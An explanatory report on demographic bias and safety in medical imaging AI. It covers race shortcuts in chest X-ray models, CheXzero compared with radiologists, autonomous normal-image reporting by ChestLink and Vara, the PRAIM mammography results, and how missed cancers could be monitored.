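A model can treat racial groups differently even if it isn't given the patient's race. According to *Drop the shortcuts*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that deep-learning models could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with very high accuracy. A review of lung scans, *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, describes research in which models could still do this when images were so degraded that experts could not recognise them as medical images. Age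 and tissue density did not explain this ability, and the models used every region of the image.

A model that can detect race from an X-ray can use it as a shortcut. If Black patients at the training hospital had a disease less often, or doctors recorded it less often, the model could lower its score for that disease on any image that resembled a Black patient's. A radiologist who checked the software's work would see only an ordinary X-ray and a low score, with no sign that race had affected the score. Deleting race from the patient's file would not help, because the model could still infer it from the image.

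Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether models use such shortcuts. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the disease, the training method and the settings. They froze the part of each model that extracts features from an image and measured how well those features predicted age, sex and race. Models whose features predicted these better generally had larger gaps in underdiagnosis. For "no finding", the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points for some tasks.

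These correlations don't prove that the models relied on the demographic information, because a model can store information without using it. But several training methods designed to remove the shortcuts narrowed the gaps with little loss of average accuracy, which makes the explanation more convincing.

The improvement in fairness often disappeared when the models were used at another hospital. The researchers compared 16 combinations of disease and demographic characteristic. In five of them, models that were fairer on the Boston data tended to be less fair on data from elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to stay fairer at new hospitals. A company that checks its software for bias at one hospital therefore can't assume that the result will hold at another, even if average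 accuracy stays the same.

### Comparing a model with radiologists

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues could not compare the models' bias with radiologists' own, because they took their labels from radiologists' reports. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They studied CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with their written reports instead of from disease labels. They tested it on 666 Stanford images that several specialists had labelled by hand, and compared it with three other radiologists who had read the same images.

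The model was about as accurate as the radiologists, or more accurate, on the three conditions the researchers highlight: a widened centre of the chest, fluid around the lungs and cloudy areas in the lungs. But for all three, its miss rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. The difference was greatest between white men and Black women.

This is unusually direct but fragile evidence that replacing radiologists with a model could widen a gap even if average accuracy stayed the same. If the 666 images had the same mix of patients as the whole Stanford collection, about 36 were of Black patients and only 18 of Black women, and not all of them had each condition. The paper's p-values are below 10^-80, far smaller than so few patients could support. They probably come from comparing a thousand random resamples of the same images, which can't add information about new patients.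 The model also used a threshold that balanced false positives and false negatives, unlike the threshold of a product that reports only clearly normal images.

The same study suggests why radiologists might catch some of these errors. Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience tried to guess the age, sex and race of 480 patients from their X-rays. They guessed sex well, age less well and race little better than chance. By comparison, a simple classifier trained on the model's features, given one X-ray from a Black patient and one from a patient of another race, would pick out the Black patient's 78% of the time. If radiologists can't see race in an X-ray, the image can't bias them by revealing it, although they may still learn a patient's race from the records and be influenced by it.

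In a much larger set of Boston images, CheXzero missed disease more often in women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40. Its rate of false "no finding" labels differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Although CheXzero learned without disease labels, it showed the same pattern as earlier models.

### ChestLink and the definition of normal

Oxipit's ChestLink was the first product to receive a European CE mark for reporting normal chest X-rays without human review, according to Nash and colleagues. They give no accuracy figures for it by age, sex or ethnicity, but say that some studies of chest X-ray software have found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups. Hospitals may struggle to investigate this themselves. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a review in which the demographic make-up of the training data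 was disclosed for fewer than 30% of authorised AI devices.

How developers define "normal" partly determines whose X-rays are reported without a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues counted an X-ray as normal only if it showed no abnormality at all, not even a long-standing one, and classed images with only minor findings as "unremarkable". Older people often have old scars or other lasting changes, so under a strict definition most of their X-rays would still go to a radiologist. The software would clear a larger share of younger people's X-rays, and younger people were among those whose disease the research models missed most often. A looser definition would save more work, but radiologists would also read fewer X-rays from older patients.

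A radiologist can also consider why another doctor requested the X-ray. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a more detailed scan even if the X-ray looks normal. Software that analyses only the image could correctly report it as normal and still falsely reassure the patient's doctor.

Nash and colleagues say that about 330,000 X-rays in the UK had waited more than 30 days for a report, and that the country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. Software that cleared normal images in minutes could let radiologists reach the abnormal ones sooner. UK rules on medical radiation currently prevent this, because they require a human to sign off every report. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

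### Vara's approval for mammograms

In September 2026, Vara, a Berlin company, announced that it had received the first CE certification for software that reports screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The software is certified as Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. The company's press release, available as VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), does not name the body that certified the software. The approval covers organised screening programmes but not women with symptoms. At least one radiologist must still read every mammogram that the software does not clear.

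Vara says that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, although European programmes generally have two radiologists read each one. Vara does not expect programmes to adopt autonomous reporting immediately, since each country's screening guidelines would have to allow it.

The press release describes PRAIM, a German study that Vara funded, as an important part of the evidence. But *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) points out that PRAIM tested software that assisted radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the study's results for 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

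Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose whether to use the software. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal, and its "safety net" warned radiologists who had judged a highly suspicious mammogram to be clear. After adjusting for which radiologists used the software and when, the researchers estimated that using it raised the number of cancers found from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 women, without increasing the number of women recalled for further tests.

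The study offers indirect evidence about autonomous use, because radiologists also read the 262,055 mammograms (56.7% of the total) that the software had tagged as normal. They recalled 3,067 of the women and found cancer in 45. If nobody had read these mammograms, the programme would have missed those 45 cancers, 1.6% of all the cancers it found, but about 3,000 healthy women would have avoided a recall.

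Eisemann and colleagues then simulated a programme in which the software cleared the tagged mammograms automatically and helped radiologists read the rest. It still found an estimated 16.7% more cancers than ordinary double reading and recalled 15% fewer women. Most of the gain would remain because the safety net, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, depends on mammograms that radiologists would still read.

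The software probably missed more than these 45 cancers. Both radiologists may have overlooked some of the others, and the tag may have made them less careful. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged mammograms when at least one of them used the software, compared with 2.3 when neither did. That difference could be due to chance or to radiologists' choices about when to use the software. If the tag caused it, radiologists were missing cancers they would otherwise have found, even though they still read every image. Follow-up over two to three years should reveal more of the missed cancers.

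Eisemann and colleagues publish some results by group, but only for assisted reading. With the software's help, estimated cancer detection rose by 12% among women in their fifties and 23% among women in their sixties. It rose by 17% in women with less dense breasts and 19% in women with dense breasts, in which tumours are harder to see. The researchers give only overall results for the simulation, and they do not analyse ethnicity. Vara's announcement of the certification contains no accuracy figures.

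### Watching for missed cancers

Vara attributes its approval largely to a monitoring system called ATMON. ATMON tracks each site's equipment, recall rate and cancer detection rate, among other things, and returns the site to full human reading if any of them moves outside set limits. This could catch a sudden failure, such as the software misreading images from a new mammography machine.

A slow or unequal failure would be much harder to detect. An average PRAIM site screened about 38,000 women and found 240 cancers over the study. If no radiologist had read the mammograms the software marked normal, the site would have missed about four of those cancers. If the software's miss rate then doubled, the site would miss another four, but a total of 240 commonly varies by 15 in either direction by chance. A doubling in only one ethnic group would change the total even less, and Vara does not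 mention monitoring by group.

Nash and colleagues suggest re-reading a random sample of chest X-rays, but the same check on mammograms would find few of the missed cancers. A 5% sample of PRAIM's tagged mammograms would be about 13,000 images and include roughly two of the 45 cancers. A screening programme could learn more by recording which women develop cancer after an automatic normal report, along with their age, breast density and ethnicity, although this would take years.

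A British study of a different product shows that such checks are possible. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services and followed the women for 39 months. The software detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. Both figures are low partly because the total includes cancers that appeared after the screening. The researchers found no systematic differences between demographic groups, but they tested the software as a replacement for the second reader, so a radiologist would still have seen every mammogram.

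When researchers ran the software at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, its scores had shifted and they had to reset the threshold. If software clears mammograms by itself, a similar shift could make a cautious threshold too lax, and the software could miss more cancers before anyone noticed.
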